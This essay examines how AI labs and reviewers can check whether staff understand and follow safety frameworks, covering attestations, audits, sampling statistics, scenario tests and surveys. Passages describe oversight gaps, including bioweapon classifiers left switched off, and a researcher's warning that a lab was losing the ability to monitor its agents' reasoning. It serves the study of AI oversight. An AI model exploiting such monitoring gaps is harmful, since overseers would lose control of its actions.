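If OpenAI's leaders had asked Robinson to brief back the Preparedness Framework, he would presumably have done it perfectly. They would have learned that a senior member of the safety staff understood the rules, but not that he thought the company's whole approach was inadequate. To learn that, they would have had to ask what he thought of the approach and be willing to hear the answer. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* reports his view that he should have stayed and fought for a shift in thinking,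 but that the pace made this nearly impossible.

Others had left with similar complaints before Robinson. When Jan Leike, OpenAI's head of alignment, resigned in 2024, he said that the company had put "shiny products" ahead of safety (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). Anthropic has had a milder case. Mrinank Sharma, who led its Safeguards Research team, left in February 2026 and wrote that he had repeatedly seen "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions" (Entrepreneur, *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic*). He didn't say which actions he meant, so we can't tell from his letter whether Anthropic broke or neglected any particular rule.

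People who leave on good terms seldom publish essays about it, so these accounts are bound to be more negative than the average employee's opinion. The favourable accounts have the opposite bias because many come from the companies themselves, such as Anthropic's 2024 praise for its employees' suggestions.

People who have resigned have less to lose by being frank, so a lab could have someone from outside their team ask them about the safety rules in an exit interview. People who have just moved to another team may be even better to ask. They know how their old team really worked, they no longer depend on its manager, and most of them have no grievance.

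### When to believe the answer

A conversation is good evidence of understanding if someone who had misunderstood the rule would probably have answered differently. "I've read it and I'm comfortable with it" is weak evidence, because people say that whether or not they understand the rule. An engineer who explains what she would do in a situation she hasn't seen before, and gives a reason that fits the rule's purpose, very likely understands it. But her answer is evidence only of what she understood that day, and a leader who has talked to the six most confident of 300 engineers shouldn't assume that the rest are like them.

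An answer is also more credible when giving it could get the person into trouble. If an engineer admits her team usually skips the second approval, the leader should probably believe her, since she gains little by making it up. If she says her team never skips it, that may be true, but she would have a reason to say so even if it weren't. For the same reason, a leader who hasn't heard any bad news for six months should be more worried than one who hears some every week, unless there is other evidence that things are going well. Anonymous reporting channels can make speaking up less risky, but they don't help someone who thinks nobody will act.

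Leaders are more likely to find out if they ask about things they can check. It is easy for staff to answer yes to "Do you always run these tests offline?", but if a leader asks "Which profile did your last test use?", the two of them can look up the answer in the logs. If the log shows the wrong profile, the leader's immediate response will probably affect whether anyone on that team tells him about a mistake again.

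## What do formal compliance reports and audits establish?

A leader can do a small audit by asking an engineer which network profile she used and then looking it up in the logs. Labs also run more formal checks on a schedule, which leave a record that a board or a regulator can read. From weakest to strongest, the main ones are attestations, noncompliance reports, internal reviews and reviews by an outside firm. They all produce a simple result, such as a percentage or a pass, and people easily conclude more from it than the check can support.

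### Attestations

An attestation is a signed or clicked statement that someone has read or followed a rule. Suppose the invented lab sends its standard on offline cyber tests to 300 engineers, and 294 of them click "I have read and understood this". The lab can report 98% completion, but that figure only measures how many engineers clicked. If the standard takes ten minutes to read and the typical engineer clicked after 40 seconds, most of them can't have read it properly.

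A click shows that the rule reached a person's screen, and it makes it harder for that person to claim later that they never received it. The six missing clicks may be more useful than the 294 recorded ones, because someone can ask those six people what happened.

A more specific statement is better evidence. If a team lead signs "My team launched 14 cyber tests last quarter, all with the profile *isolated*", a reviewer can check that against the logs, and the lead will probably look at them herself before signing. Even so, *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) puts signed statements by management in the most superficial of its four tiers of evidence, along with organisation charts and press releases.

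### Reports from staff

A noncompliance report is a report by staff that the lab may have broken its own policy. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy lets staff submit one anonymously or under their own name. They can choose among recipients that include the Responsible Scaling Officer and at least one executive who doesn't report to that officer. If the report concerns the officer, at least one recipient must be a board member. The company promises to investigate promptly, correct any violations it confirms, document its findings and protect the reporter from retaliation.

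The board gets a quarterly update on these reports, including those Anthropic couldn't substantiate. That seems wise, because three mistaken reports about the same clause suggest that the clause is unclear. If Anthropic confirms a report and finds a material safety risk, it must promptly notify the board and can choose to notify the public.

The number of reports depends on how many breaches there are and on how willing staff are to report them, so a lab with more breaches can have fewer reports. Suppose one lab has 100 breaches in a year and its staff report 3% of them, while another has 30 and its staff report 40%. The first lab's board hears of 3 breaches and the second's hears of 12. A director who compared these counts would probably prefer the first lab, although it has more than three times as many breaches.

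Reports also miss most misunderstandings, but informal inquiries may catch some of them. According to Anthropic's record of policy updates, the company revised its reporting rules in February 2026 and gave employees a way to ask informally about possible violations. An engineer who is unsure can use this without accusing a colleague. If eight people ask about the same clause in one quarter, the lab can tell that the clause needs rewriting.

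Staff may have reasons not to use a reporting channel even when the written policy is good. The reviewers for the Future of Life Institute considered Meta's whistleblowing policy reasonable in quality, but thought the company undermined it by actively enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, a contract not to criticise an employer. Anthropic promises that no such agreement will stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns or from disclosing that the agreement exists.

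### When a lab checks itself

Anthropic also commits to reviewing its implementation of the policy "regularly", without specifying an interval. Its 2024 review found the late tests and the missing techniques. Insiders knew which techniques a competent evaluator would have used, which an outsider with a checklist might not have known. A year into the policy, Anthropic published two lessons it had drawn, one of which was that it needed a better process for tracking its own compliance.

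Insiders also share the company's blind spots. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes one. Anthropic uses programs called classifiers to block attempts to get help with biological weapons. From May 2025 to April 2026, they didn't run on the platforms where outside workers talk to Anthropic's models and rate the answers. A setting meant only for internal use had turned off both the blocking and the logging.

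In February 2026, in the middle of those eleven months, Anthropic published its first Risk Report, which rated the risk as very low. In August the company conceded that the February report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface", and changed its rating for that period to low. The February assessment could have been honest. If asked whether the filters were running, the classifier team would probably have said yes, because they were running everywhere the team had thought to look. Anthropic concluded that it was now more likely to have other problems of this kind that it didn't know about.

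For the August report, Anthropic tried a new kind of internal reviewer, one of its own models, Mythos 5. It gave the model access to internal Slack channels, documents and code, and asked whether the draft misrepresented or left out anything the company knew. After 24 minutes, the model wrote a review calling the draft largely faithful but criticising one section as "more reassuring than the full record supports". It also objected that Anthropic had fully redacted an incident the public should know about in some form. Anthropic published the criticisms, called them fair, and released the report without addressing them in more detail.

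No employee could read that much internal material in 24 minutes, and a model has no career to protect. But the model is a product of the company it was reviewing, a conflict of interest acknowledged at the start of the review. Its criticisms are more convincing than its general approval, since a biased reviewer would have approved anyway.

### An outside firm

Anthropic is supposed to have a third party check about once a year whether it kept the main procedural promises in its policy. The review will "focus on procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". A reviewer could confirm that a Risk Report came out within six months of the last one, that at least 200 employees received the full text, and that the board received its quarterly updates. The quality of the report's reasoning is outside the review's focus. Staff understanding of the policy is probably outside it too, because the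 policy doesn't promise that staff will understand it.

An outside review of procedure is still worth paying for. Homewood and colleagues cite research from other industries which found that employees did better work when they expected an audit, and that they sometimes told auditors about problems they had kept from senior management. But the reviewer's independence has limits. Audit firms want to be rehired, and a small firm with one very large client has a strong motive to find no problems. A firm that also sells model evaluations to the lab has a similar conflict of interest.

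It is also hard to find one firm that is good at the whole job. Homewood and colleagues rate the four big accounting firms high on compliance reviews and low on knowledge of AI, and they rate testing organisations such as METR low on compliance reviews and high on knowledge of AI. An accountant who hears that a test ran in a sandbox might write that down without asking what the sandbox was connected to. A METR evaluator would ask, but may never have planned an audit. Homewood and colleagues suggest that a company that wants to go beyond the minimum hire both kinds of firm.

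By 2025, Anthropic and G42 had both committed to outside compliance reviews. Anthropic doesn't appear to have published a result from one, and version 3.4 doesn't require it to. It could at least announce that a review took place. Nuclear power plants can disclose that they have had an international peer review, even though the findings are confidential. Currently, the public can't tell whether a review happened or, if it did, whether it went well.

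An outside review of a different kind did become public. In its February Risk Report, Anthropic argued that the catastrophic risk from its models automating research was very low. METR read that section along with some non-public material, and its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concluded, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion." METR was criticizing Anthropic's argument that the risk was very low, not claiming that the risk was high.

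METR's review was much closer to an adequacy review. A procedural reviewer would have noted that Anthropic had published a Risk Report with a section on automated research, and passed it. METR published two versions of its review, one of the report as it first received it and one anticipating Anthropic's changes. METR (2026) recommends the first version and documents the differences, so readers can see how Anthropic's revisions affected the verdict.

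Anthropic's policy makes outside review of most Risk Reports optional unless the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that oversees the company alongside its board, requests it. According to The Next Web, the Trust had not requested a review by August.

### Four kinds of evidence

What a reviewer can find out depends on what the lab lets them see. Homewood and colleagues sort the possible evidence into four tiers. The right-hand column below applies each tier to the invented lab's offline rule.

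| Tier | Typical sources | What a reviewer might learn |
|---|---|---|
| Structural | Organisation charts, board minutes, public statements | The lab has the rule, and the head of security approves exceptions |
| Procedural | Internal documents, approval emails, request tickets | The runbook names the right profile, and all nine exceptions last year have a written approval |
| Operational | Staff interviews, meetings, watching the work from start to finish | When a package won't install, engineers copy it from a machine that is online |
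| Technical | System logs, tests of live systems | Three tests had an outside connection, and the mirror can be reached from the isolated network |

A reviewer who saw only the first two tiers would give this lab an excellent report. No document mentions the workaround with the package, because people don't write down how they get around a procedure. The reviewer would find it only by sitting beside an engineer, or by having the logs and knowing what to look for.

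The operational tier is also the only one that provides direct evidence of whether staff understand a policy, because there the reviewer can ask someone why the tests run offline. Yet the "minimalist" review that Homewood and colleagues describe uses only structural sources. Their middle option adds procedural sources and staff interviews, and only the most thorough option uses all four tiers.

Labs have a reason to limit reviewers' access, because a reviewer who can read the logs and test the network learns where the weak points are. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that counted 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. Interviews seem like a good compromise, because an engineer can explain what a rule is for without revealing anything a thief could use.

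### Five controls, all in place

A reviewer first has to turn the policy into something measurable. The easiest way is to grade each sentence of the policy as written. Anyone can follow the result, but a lab could meet a commitment to "solicit internal and external feedback" on a report with either a month of debate or one email to a friend. Homewood and colleagues warn that reviews of vague commitments can become box-ticking.

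A second approach breaks the policy into objectives and lists the controls, meaning the specific policies, processes or technical measures, that should achieve each one. Homewood and colleagues give a mock example. The objective is to keep a safety case accurate after the lab has released the model. There are five controls, each marked yes or no:

- two team members are designated as monitors of the safety case
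- the on-call engineer has a protocol for escalating incidents
- product managers have a system for sorting user feedback
- someone reviews the threat model every quarter
- the team holds a check-in meeting after each release

Suppose the safety case rests on the claim that the model can't reach the internet, and a product team then gives it a web browser. The argument no longer holds, but none of the lab's checks catches this. The two monitors think their job is to keep the document tidy, so they correct the version number. The on-call engineer uses the protocol for outages, but nothing is down. The feedback system ranks complaints by how many users make them, so a single user's alarming report goes to the bottom. At the quarterly review the team goes through last quarter's list of threats, and at the check-in everyone reports that their part is done.

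The reviewer can honestly write "yes" for all five controls, because each one exists and people are carrying it out. But nobody understands that the aim is to notice when the safety case stops being true. If a sixth control were added, the reviewer would probably write "yes" for that too. Asking one of the monitors what sort of change would make the safety case wrong would expose the problem in a minute or two.

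A reviewer may also miss a control that is broken. Homewood and colleagues envisage the reviewer testing a random set of controls for each objective. If one of five controls is broken and the reviewer tests two, the chance of missing the fault is 4/5 × 3/4, or 60%. Testing three lowers it to 40%.

The third approach grades the maturity of each process on a scale from 1 to 5. At level 1, people react to events without a formal process, and at level 5, the company is among the best in the world at that process. Companies often aim for level 3, a fully defined process that they carry out consistently. For example, a lab that promised to forecast when models will reach dangerous capabilities would be at level 1 if it made few or no forecasts. At level 3 it would make forecasts consistently and use them in decisions, and at level 4 it would also track their accuracy.

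Grading maturity can pick up gradual improvement, which a yes-or-no assessment can't. Tracking accuracy gives a lab some chance of discovering that it has misunderstood something. At lower maturity levels, which don't include this tracking, a team can consistently follow a defined process and still be wrong, like the monitors who tidied the version number after every release. Homewood and colleagues also point out that grading maturity is expensive and can favour endless improvement of a process over a single fix that would solve the problem.

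### Sixty tests without a failure

Reviewers usually can't look at everything, so they take a sample. Say the invented lab ran 2,000 cyber tests last year. A reviewer picks 60 at random, checks the network log for each, and finds that all 60 ran offline.

If the true share of tests that broke the rule is *p*, the chance of drawing 60 without a single failure is (1 − *p*)⁶⁰. To find the highest failure rate that is still compatible with this result at 95% confidence, set that chance to 5%:

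(1 − *p*)⁶⁰ = 0.05

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 0.049

If the lab's failure rate were nearly 5%, or almost 100 tests a year with a connection they shouldn't have had, a reviewer would still find no failures in a sample of 60 one time in twenty. If one of the 60 had failed, the upper limit on the failure rate would be about 7.7%.

If a sample has no violations, dividing 3 by the number of cases gives a quick estimate of the upper limit on the violation rate. Getting that limit below 1% takes 299 clean cases, and getting it below 0.1% takes 2,995, which is more tests than the lab ran. When a rule keeps a model with hacking skills off the internet, one failure could cause an incident, so the lab should have software check the log of every test.

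The calculation also assumes that the cases are independent, and at a lab they often aren't. Engineers copy their setup from whoever sits next to them, so whole teams tend to get a rule right or wrong together. In the extreme case, 60 tests from six teams amount to six observations, and a clean result is compatible with 39% of teams breaking the rule. A reviewer would do better to take two tests from each of 30 teams. Missed failures also raise the limit. If the reviewer would spot only 80% of the failures they looked at, the limit for 60 independent cases rises from 4.9% to about 6.1%.

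Anthropic's missing filters are a good test of this reasoning. When the company discovered the gap, it had the model Claude Sonnet 5 search everything people had typed during the affected period, rather than a sample. The search flagged 1,197 transcripts as high-risk, including 757 from Anthropic's own teams, 378 from red-teaming exercises, and 62 from neither. Staff read all 62, along with 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

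Red-teaming transcripts are supposed to look alarming, so it was reasonable to read only some of them. But Anthropic also acknowledged that before April 2026 a malicious person could probably have got hired by one of its vendors, and a red-teaming job would have given them cover. If the 30 transcripts that were read came from those 378, then even if none of the 30 were bad, as many as 34 of the 378, or 9%, could be, at 95% confidence. The true number may well be zero. Reading the other 348 would have settled the question, and would have taken one person perhaps a few days.

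The case also shows that a larger sample can't make up for missing records. While the setting was on, the system didn't record the traffic it should have flagged, so an auditor who drew 60 or 6,000 cases from the log of flagged conversations would have found none from those platforms. Before trusting a sample, a reviewer has to ask what could have happened without leaving a record. The engineers who built the logging are usually the best people to ask.

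Anthropic plans to gather logs of all its critical AI development activities in one place and have AI analyse them, which it calls "eyes on everything". This would largely eliminate sampling error, though someone would still have to know which activities to log. Even a complete log records only what people did. A team can comply with a rule it has never heard of, so the log wouldn't show whether the team knew the rule.

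### Which rules did the reviewer check?

A verdict of "compliant" also depends on which version of the policy the reviewer used. An annual review of Anthropic's compliance in 2026 would have to establish which of that year's versions applied on each date. For example, an engineer who couldn't get the unredacted Risk Report would have a valid complaint on 7 July but not on 8 July.

GovAI connects safety frameworks with two state laws, California's Senate Bill 53 and New York's RAISE Act. Anthropic notes in its policy that it addresses the California bill's definition of catastrophic risk in separate compliance documents, and its list of voluntary commitments mentions a Frontier Compliance Framework alongside the Responsible Scaling Policy. Finding that the company had followed the policy exactly would therefore not establish that it had met its legal duties, and an employee who has read one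 document may not know what is in the other.

The threat of fines for breaking its own framework gives a lab a reason to check its compliance, but also a reason to avoid writing down what it finds. Homewood and colleagues note that a review could help prove negligence in court if it shows that a company knew about a potential harm and didn't respond properly. A lab can reduce this legal risk by hiring a law firm, because in many places lawyers can keep communications with clients confidential. That may let people speak more freely during the review, but it also makes outsiders less likely to see the findings.

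Vague wording also offers legal protection, but it leaves the company's engineers unsure what the policy requires. Homewood and colleagues suggest that reviewers should list the commitments they found too vague to assess. This list would help the staff who have to follow the policy as well as the auditor.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Interviews give a reviewer the best chance of discovering a misunderstanding, but only if staff speak openly. Staff may fear retaliation, doubt that anything will change, or worry about breaching a confidentiality agreement, as Homewood and colleagues point out. They may also have money at stake, because if a release would raise the company's value, everyone who owns shares in it gains from a clean review.

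On 1 October 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed three people from its safety teams, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, which gave its employees a further reason to be careful. A company spokesperson said the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to Geo News (2026). Two of them had helped investigate the attack on Hugging Face. Korbak had been the main technical contact for METR, which examined the company's internal records with another research group, Redwood Research.

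A week later the three published a letter to OpenAI's board members and safety committees. They also gave accounts of their firing on X, which KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* and The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) quote at length. Korbak said the company had told him, verbally and without details, that it fired him over how he had communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote. He believed he was really fired for warning that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think.

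Balesni said he had been told he talked too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied, and he called the grounds a pretext. The letter said he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing anything, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

Wang, by contrast, said the company had dismissed her for accessing an executive's email. She said she had once needed that access for work and could not get the IT department to remove it afterwards.

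OpenAI rejected all this. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reproduces a note of 9 October in which the company's research leaders wrote that the three had broken "clear policies on handling sensitive information". They said an investigation had found a breach of trust beyond what the letter described, and that the company had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. OpenAI also told NPR, in a report carried by KJZZ, that each of the three had violated policies more than once, and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. It agreed with the letter's recommendations, including using outside assessors, and said it was finalising contracts with several.

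Outsiders can't settle this dispute, because OpenAI has published neither the policies nor the details of the case. It has a fair reason for keeping personnel matters private. Both sides could be sincere. Korbak's job was to give METR information, so the dispute must be about which information he could share, and a company lawyer and a researcher could easily disagree about that. If so, the policy was less clear than the company thought. It's also possible that the three knew exactly what the policy prohibited and violated it anyway, or that managers enforced a real rule only against people who had annoyed them.

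Going by Wang's account, a better access control would have prevented the problem. If her access had expired automatically when she stopped needing it, nobody would have had to rely on the IT department or on her restraint.

The three researchers warned that the dismissals had made their former colleagues afraid to speak. They have an obvious interest in saying so, and nobody has published a measurement of this effect, but it is plausible whoever is right about the dismissals. An OpenAI engineer who read the news in October learned that the person whose job was to talk to METR had been dismissed, apparently over how he did that job, but she couldn't find out what he had done wrong. If an assessor asks her an awkward question next month, the safe course is to answer it narrowly and volunteer nothing. METR can still read the logs, but it relies on staff like her to point out when one is missing.

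OpenAI could do something about this without reopening the three cases. Homewood and colleagues recommend that managers explain to staff exactly what their legal obligations are, how far confidentiality agreements extend and what they should share with a reviewer. OpenAI could start with the contracts it is negotiating with its assessors. These could include a plain list of what any employee may show an assessor without asking, and name someone who will answer questions about anything else quickly and in writing.

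Assessors can also help by choosing whom to interview, seeing people in private, and speaking to enough of them that nobody can work out who said what. They should also report how many people declined to talk.

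## How can understanding itself be tested, and what has been measured?

An assessor learns far more by describing a situation and asking an engineer what she would do than by asking, "Do you understand the rule on offline tests?" The direct question takes only ten seconds, and the answers add up to a percentage that looks good in a report. Asking about a situation takes longer, but it is more informative because her answer can turn out to be wrong.

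### Why people overrate their own understanding

Suppose the invented lab surveys its 300 engineers anonymously, and 92% agree with the statement "I understand the rule on offline cyber tests". One of them thinks the rule covers hacking exercises used for training, and another thinks it covers only evaluations. Both honestly tick "agree", because the rule makes sense to them and nothing in the survey shows them that it could be read another way. Anonymity helps people who are embarrassed to admit that they don't understand a rule, but not people who don't realize they have misunderstood it.

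Psychologists have measured a similar effect with everyday objects. Rozenblit and Keil (2002), in *The Misunderstood Limits of Folk Science*, asked people to rate how well they understood devices such as zips and flush toilets. The participants then wrote step-by-step explanations of how some of the devices work and rated their understanding again. Their ratings fell, apparently because they noticed while writing what they couldn't explain.

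Participants were much less overconfident about facts and procedures than about explanations of how things work. If this carries over to a lab, an engineer who says she knows which network profile to pick is probably right, but her claim to know why the rule exists deserves less trust. The comparison is loose, though, because the experiment asked about objects such as zips and did not test whether people misread what someone else meant.

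### Writing a scenario test

A scenario test describes short situations to staff and asks what they would do in each.

The first step is to go through the rule phrase by phrase and write cases that fall near the edge of each phrase. The invented lab's standard applies to "any evaluation that asks a model to find or exploit a software flaw", so one case could be a coding test in which the model happens to look for bugs, and another could be a set of hacking exercises that a team uses for training. The standard also says that the head of security approves exceptions in writing, so a third case could have him approve a request with a thumbs-up in a chat window. Old support tickets are a good source of cases because they describe situations that came up at work. The right answer should be to go ahead in roughly half the cases, because otherwise someone who refuses everything could score well.

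Next, the people who wrote the rule need to answer every case separately and in writing before any staff see the test. Otherwise, they may later accept a different answer because its reasoning sounds right, as some battalion commanders did in the Army experiment. If their written answers disagree, the rule is unclear, and they should settle the case and rewrite the rule before testing anyone else. Somebody should also check the answers against the lab's higher-level policy, in case the working rule contradicts it, as Meta says its chatbot standards did.

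Then staff who work under the rule take the test, one at a time. They can look up anything they would normally look up, because the lab wants to know how they would act, not what they have memorised. For each case they choose one of three answers: go ahead, don't go ahead, or ask someone. They also give a one-sentence reason, because someone can choose correctly without understanding the rule, as when an engineer keeps a test offline only to prevent cheating.

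Finally, the lab compares the share of each group that gave the authors' answer. This table shows invented results for four of the cases.

| Case | Authors' answer | Researchers | Infrastructure engineers | On-call staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connect a hacking test to the internet, because its answers aren't online | Don't | 90% | 95% | 90% |
| Connect a coding test that includes finding bugs | Don't | 45% | 85% | 80% |
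| Connect hacking exercises used for training | Don't | 35% | 40% | 30% |
| Install a missing package from the internal mirror | Go ahead | 95% | 95% | 50% |

Researchers get the bug-finding test wrong much more often than the other groups, so the lab should explain that case to researchers only. Most people in every group would connect the training exercises, which suggests that the problem is the standard's wording. It refers to an "evaluation", and staff are reading that word literally. Half of the on-call staff would let a run crash when they could have used the mirror, which is also a misunderstanding but does little harm.

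With 20 people in each group, a result of 45% is compatible with a true figure from about 26% to 66%, so the lab should act on large gaps and ignore small ones. A full test of 20 cases at two minutes each would take 60 people a total of 40 hours.

Staff will soon share the answers, so each test needs new cases. If managers use the scores in performance reviews, teams will rehearse for the test. As with a brief-back, an engineer who is calm at her desk can give an answer that she wouldn't act on at two in the morning.

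### When 80% agreement isn't enough

A lab can also compare two people's decisions with each other, which is useful when either person might approve the same request. Suppose two engineers decide the same 100 cases without conferring. They agree on 80, and each permits 70.

Two engineers who permit most cases will often agree by chance, so high agreement doesn't by itself show that they understand the policy. If each permitted 70% of cases at random, both would permit a given case 49% of the time (0.7 × 0.7) and both would refuse it 9% of the time (0.3 × 0.3). They would agree on 58% of cases without reading any of them.

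Cohen's kappa, a statistic that the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this. It takes the agreement beyond chance and divides it by the most there could have been:

κ = (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) = 0.22 / 0.42 ≈ 0.52

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance, so these two engineers are about halfway between. Landis and Koch (1977) proposed a widely used scale on which 0.41 to 0.60 counts as "moderate", although they admitted their cut-offs were arbitrary.

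"Moderate" is too kind a word for a safety rule, as the individual decisions show.

| | Second engineer permits | Second engineer refuses |
|---|---|---|
| **First engineer permits** | 60 | 10 |
| **First engineer refuses** | 10 | 20 |

The first engineer would refuse 30 cases, and the second would permit 10 of those. A researcher with a doubtful test could therefore improve the odds of approval by submitting it when the second engineer is on shift.

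Raw agreement is even more misleading when refusals are rare. Suppose each engineer permits 95 of the 100 cases and they agree on 92. Each refuses five cases, but only one of those is the same. Chance alone would give 90.5% agreement, so kappa is only about 0.16. Such a low score seems right for a rule meant to stop a few dangerous runs, though statisticians sometimes complain that kappa is too harsh in such lopsided samples.

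Estimating kappa precisely takes many cases. With 100 cases, the 95% confidence interval around a kappa of 0.52 runs from about 0.34 to 0.71. With 20, it runs from about 0.1 to 0.9, which is too wide to be of much use for a single pair, although the lab could still learn something by averaging over many pairs.

Two engineers who share a misreading will have a kappa of 1, so the lab also has to compare each of them with the authors' answers. Kappa also doesn't depend on the direction of a mistake, so wrongly connecting a dangerous model to the internet counts the same as wrongly delaying a harmless test.

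### What the EU code says about staff

The glossary in the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) suggests that a company report how much people agree when they label the results of a model evaluation ("inter-annotator agreement"). To find out whether staff understand the company's safety framework, it suggests a survey instead.

The code helps developers show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its Safety and Security chapter applies only to the most advanced models, and the chairs who led its drafting assumed that about 5 to 15 companies would fall under it. Measure 8.3, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, requires companies that sign the chapter to promote a "healthy risk culture" and lists seven example indicators. One is that leadership is "clearly communicating the Signatory's Framework to staff". Another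 is that anonymous surveys find that staff are comfortable raising concerns, know the channels for doing so, and "understand the Signatory's Framework".

That phrase has little legal force. The code is voluntary, and a company can show compliance with the Act in other ways. Following the code isn't conclusive evidence of compliance either. The surveys are only examples, in a list joined by "and/or", so a signatory could promote a healthy culture without running any. The code is firmer about who is responsible for risk. It presumes that a company has met that measure if it makes certain appointments, such as an executive who monitors risk and doesn't also run research or product development, but it makes no such presumption for culture.

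The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that have signed the whole code, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon. xAI has signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta isn't on the list. The Commission's enforcement powers were due to start on 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

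No signatory appears to have published a survey of whether its staff understand its framework. The code doesn't require signatories to publish one, only summaries of their frameworks and of reports on individual models, and only where these are needed to assess or reduce risk. Some signatories may well have run a survey and kept the results private.

They also have to assess their frameworks at least once a year after releasing a model. The assessment covers whether the framework is adequate and whether the company has followed it, including any breaches and the reasons for them. A misunderstanding could appear among those reasons, but only after it had led to a breach that the company noticed.

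The easiest way for a signatory to survey its staff is to ask whether they understand the framework, but this has all the problems of the 92% figure. The code doesn't specify a method, though under it companies should interpret its measures in light of their purpose, which is to assess and reduce risk. On that reading, a survey that gives staff about six cases to decide is a better way to "find" that they understand the framework than one that asks them to rate their own understanding. The survey could still be anonymous if respondents gave only their team.

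### Who has asked the staff?

The Future of Life Institute sends its questionnaires to companies, so the answers are the companies' own accounts and don't measure what staff know. Five companies answered in 2026: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai. Nearly half of the questions were about their whistleblowing policies.

One question from the previous edition shows the limits of this. The Future of Life Institute (2025) asked whether a company requires certain safeguards when it deploys a model broadly among its own staff, such as logging all inputs and outputs and keeping the logs for at least 30 days. A company could truthfully answer yes even if half its engineers had never heard of the requirement. In the questionnaire for Anthropic, the Future of Life Institute (2025) also told companies whose whistleblowing policies differ by region to answer for the policy that covers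 most of their frontier AI managers, researchers and engineers. This simplification is sensible, but it leaves out a small office with its own policy.

The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit, worked with Coventry University to develop a survey for AI lab staff, which the university's ethics board approved. It covers what concerns people are aware of, what stops them from speaking up, how companies evaluate concerns, and which channels staff can use. Any employee of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic or Meta can take part. The core survey takes five minutes, and an optional extension takes ten. Respondents can skip any question, including which company they work for.

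AIWI plans to publish a report, but no results appear to be public yet, so the number of respondents is unknown. People who volunteer to answer a whistleblowing survey are likely to be more worried than their colleagues. AIWI doesn't intend to compare companies.

To keep impostors out of its anonymous survey, AIWI includes trivia that only insiders would know and removes responses that contradict themselves. It also says it monitors "metadata on survey completion", although the same page promises "no metadata collection". The two statements may refer to different kinds of data, and completion times are unlikely to identify anybody. But the survey is for people who worry about being identified, and some of them may notice the inconsistency.

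*AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports the results of a survey by Movchan Agency, a private firm. Of the AI workers surveyed, 82% had kept quiet about a concern in an internal meeting because raising it felt professionally risky, and 54% had done so more than once. Asked why, 42% mentioned fear of an industry blacklist and 40% mentioned fear of losing equity.

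The 82% figure is weaker evidence than it looks because the question covered concerns about "safety, capability, or accuracy", so someone who said nothing about an exaggerated sales demo would count towards it. "AI workers" is also a much broader group than the staff of the leading labs. And the survey measured whether people kept quiet about concerns, which doesn't show whether they understood their lab's safety policies.

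### Borrowing from factories and nuclear plants

Other industries have surveyed workers about safety for decades, but AI labs seem to have borrowed little from them. Stelling and colleagues assessed twelve frameworks and found a median score of 20% for risk governance, which includes risk culture. A company that matched the best of its peers on every governance criterion would have scored 75%. The gap between these two scores was wider than in any other part of the assessment. Stelling and colleagues suggest that this may be because governance can draw on established practice elsewhere, whereas companies are still working out how to analyse AI risks.

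Most of the surveys in other industries measure safety climate, which is workers' shared impression of how much their organisation really values safety. Dov Zohar, an Israeli psychologist, introduced the idea in 1980 with a questionnaire for workers at 20 industrial companies. Inspectors tended to rate safety programmes as more effective at companies with a better climate. The nurses in the study of executive visits answered questions of this kind.

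Nuclear regulators now publish their own tools for assessing safety and security culture. The Office for Nuclear Regulation's *A Practical Guide for Enhancing Safety Culture* (2026) is based on a British questionnaire with six dimensions, including senior leadership, line management, accountability and challenge. The International Atomic Energy Agency's *Self-assessment of Nuclear Security Culture in Facilities and Activities* combines surveys with interviews, document review and observation. It also warns that the results need detailed interpretation to show what is driving staff behaviour.

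Scores on these questionnaires have some connection with accidents. *Workplace Safety* (Christian, Bradley, Wallace and Burke, 2009) combined the results of many earlier studies. Of the factors it examined, a work group's shared safety climate had the strongest association with accidents and injuries. Workers' knowledge of safety and their motivation had the strongest association with safe behaviour. The link between knowledge and behaviour gives some support to testing knowledge directly, but workers in such studies often report their own behaviour, which can make the link look stronger than it is.

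It is less clear that a poor climate causes accidents. In another meta-analysis, *Safety Climate and Injuries* (2010), Beus, Payne, Bergman and Arthur found that injuries predicted climate scores better than climate scores predicted injuries. Workers who have just seen a colleague get hurt naturally think less of their employer's safety. The link also weakened when researchers counted injuries over a longer period. Of the things the questionnaires measured, workers' view of managers' commitment to safety predicted injuries most reliably.

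Correlations in this field are usually modest. A correlation of −0.3 would mean that climate scores account for only 9% of the variation in injuries between workplaces (0.3² = 0.09).

This method would be harder to use at an AI lab, because factories have enough injuries to count, but a lab might have one serious incident in a year, or none. If OpenAI had surveyed its staff in August 2026, the attack on Hugging Face would have dominated their answers. A good climate also isn't evidence that staff understand the rules. An engineer can believe that her managers would delay any launch for safety and still wrongly think that the offline rule doesn't apply to training.

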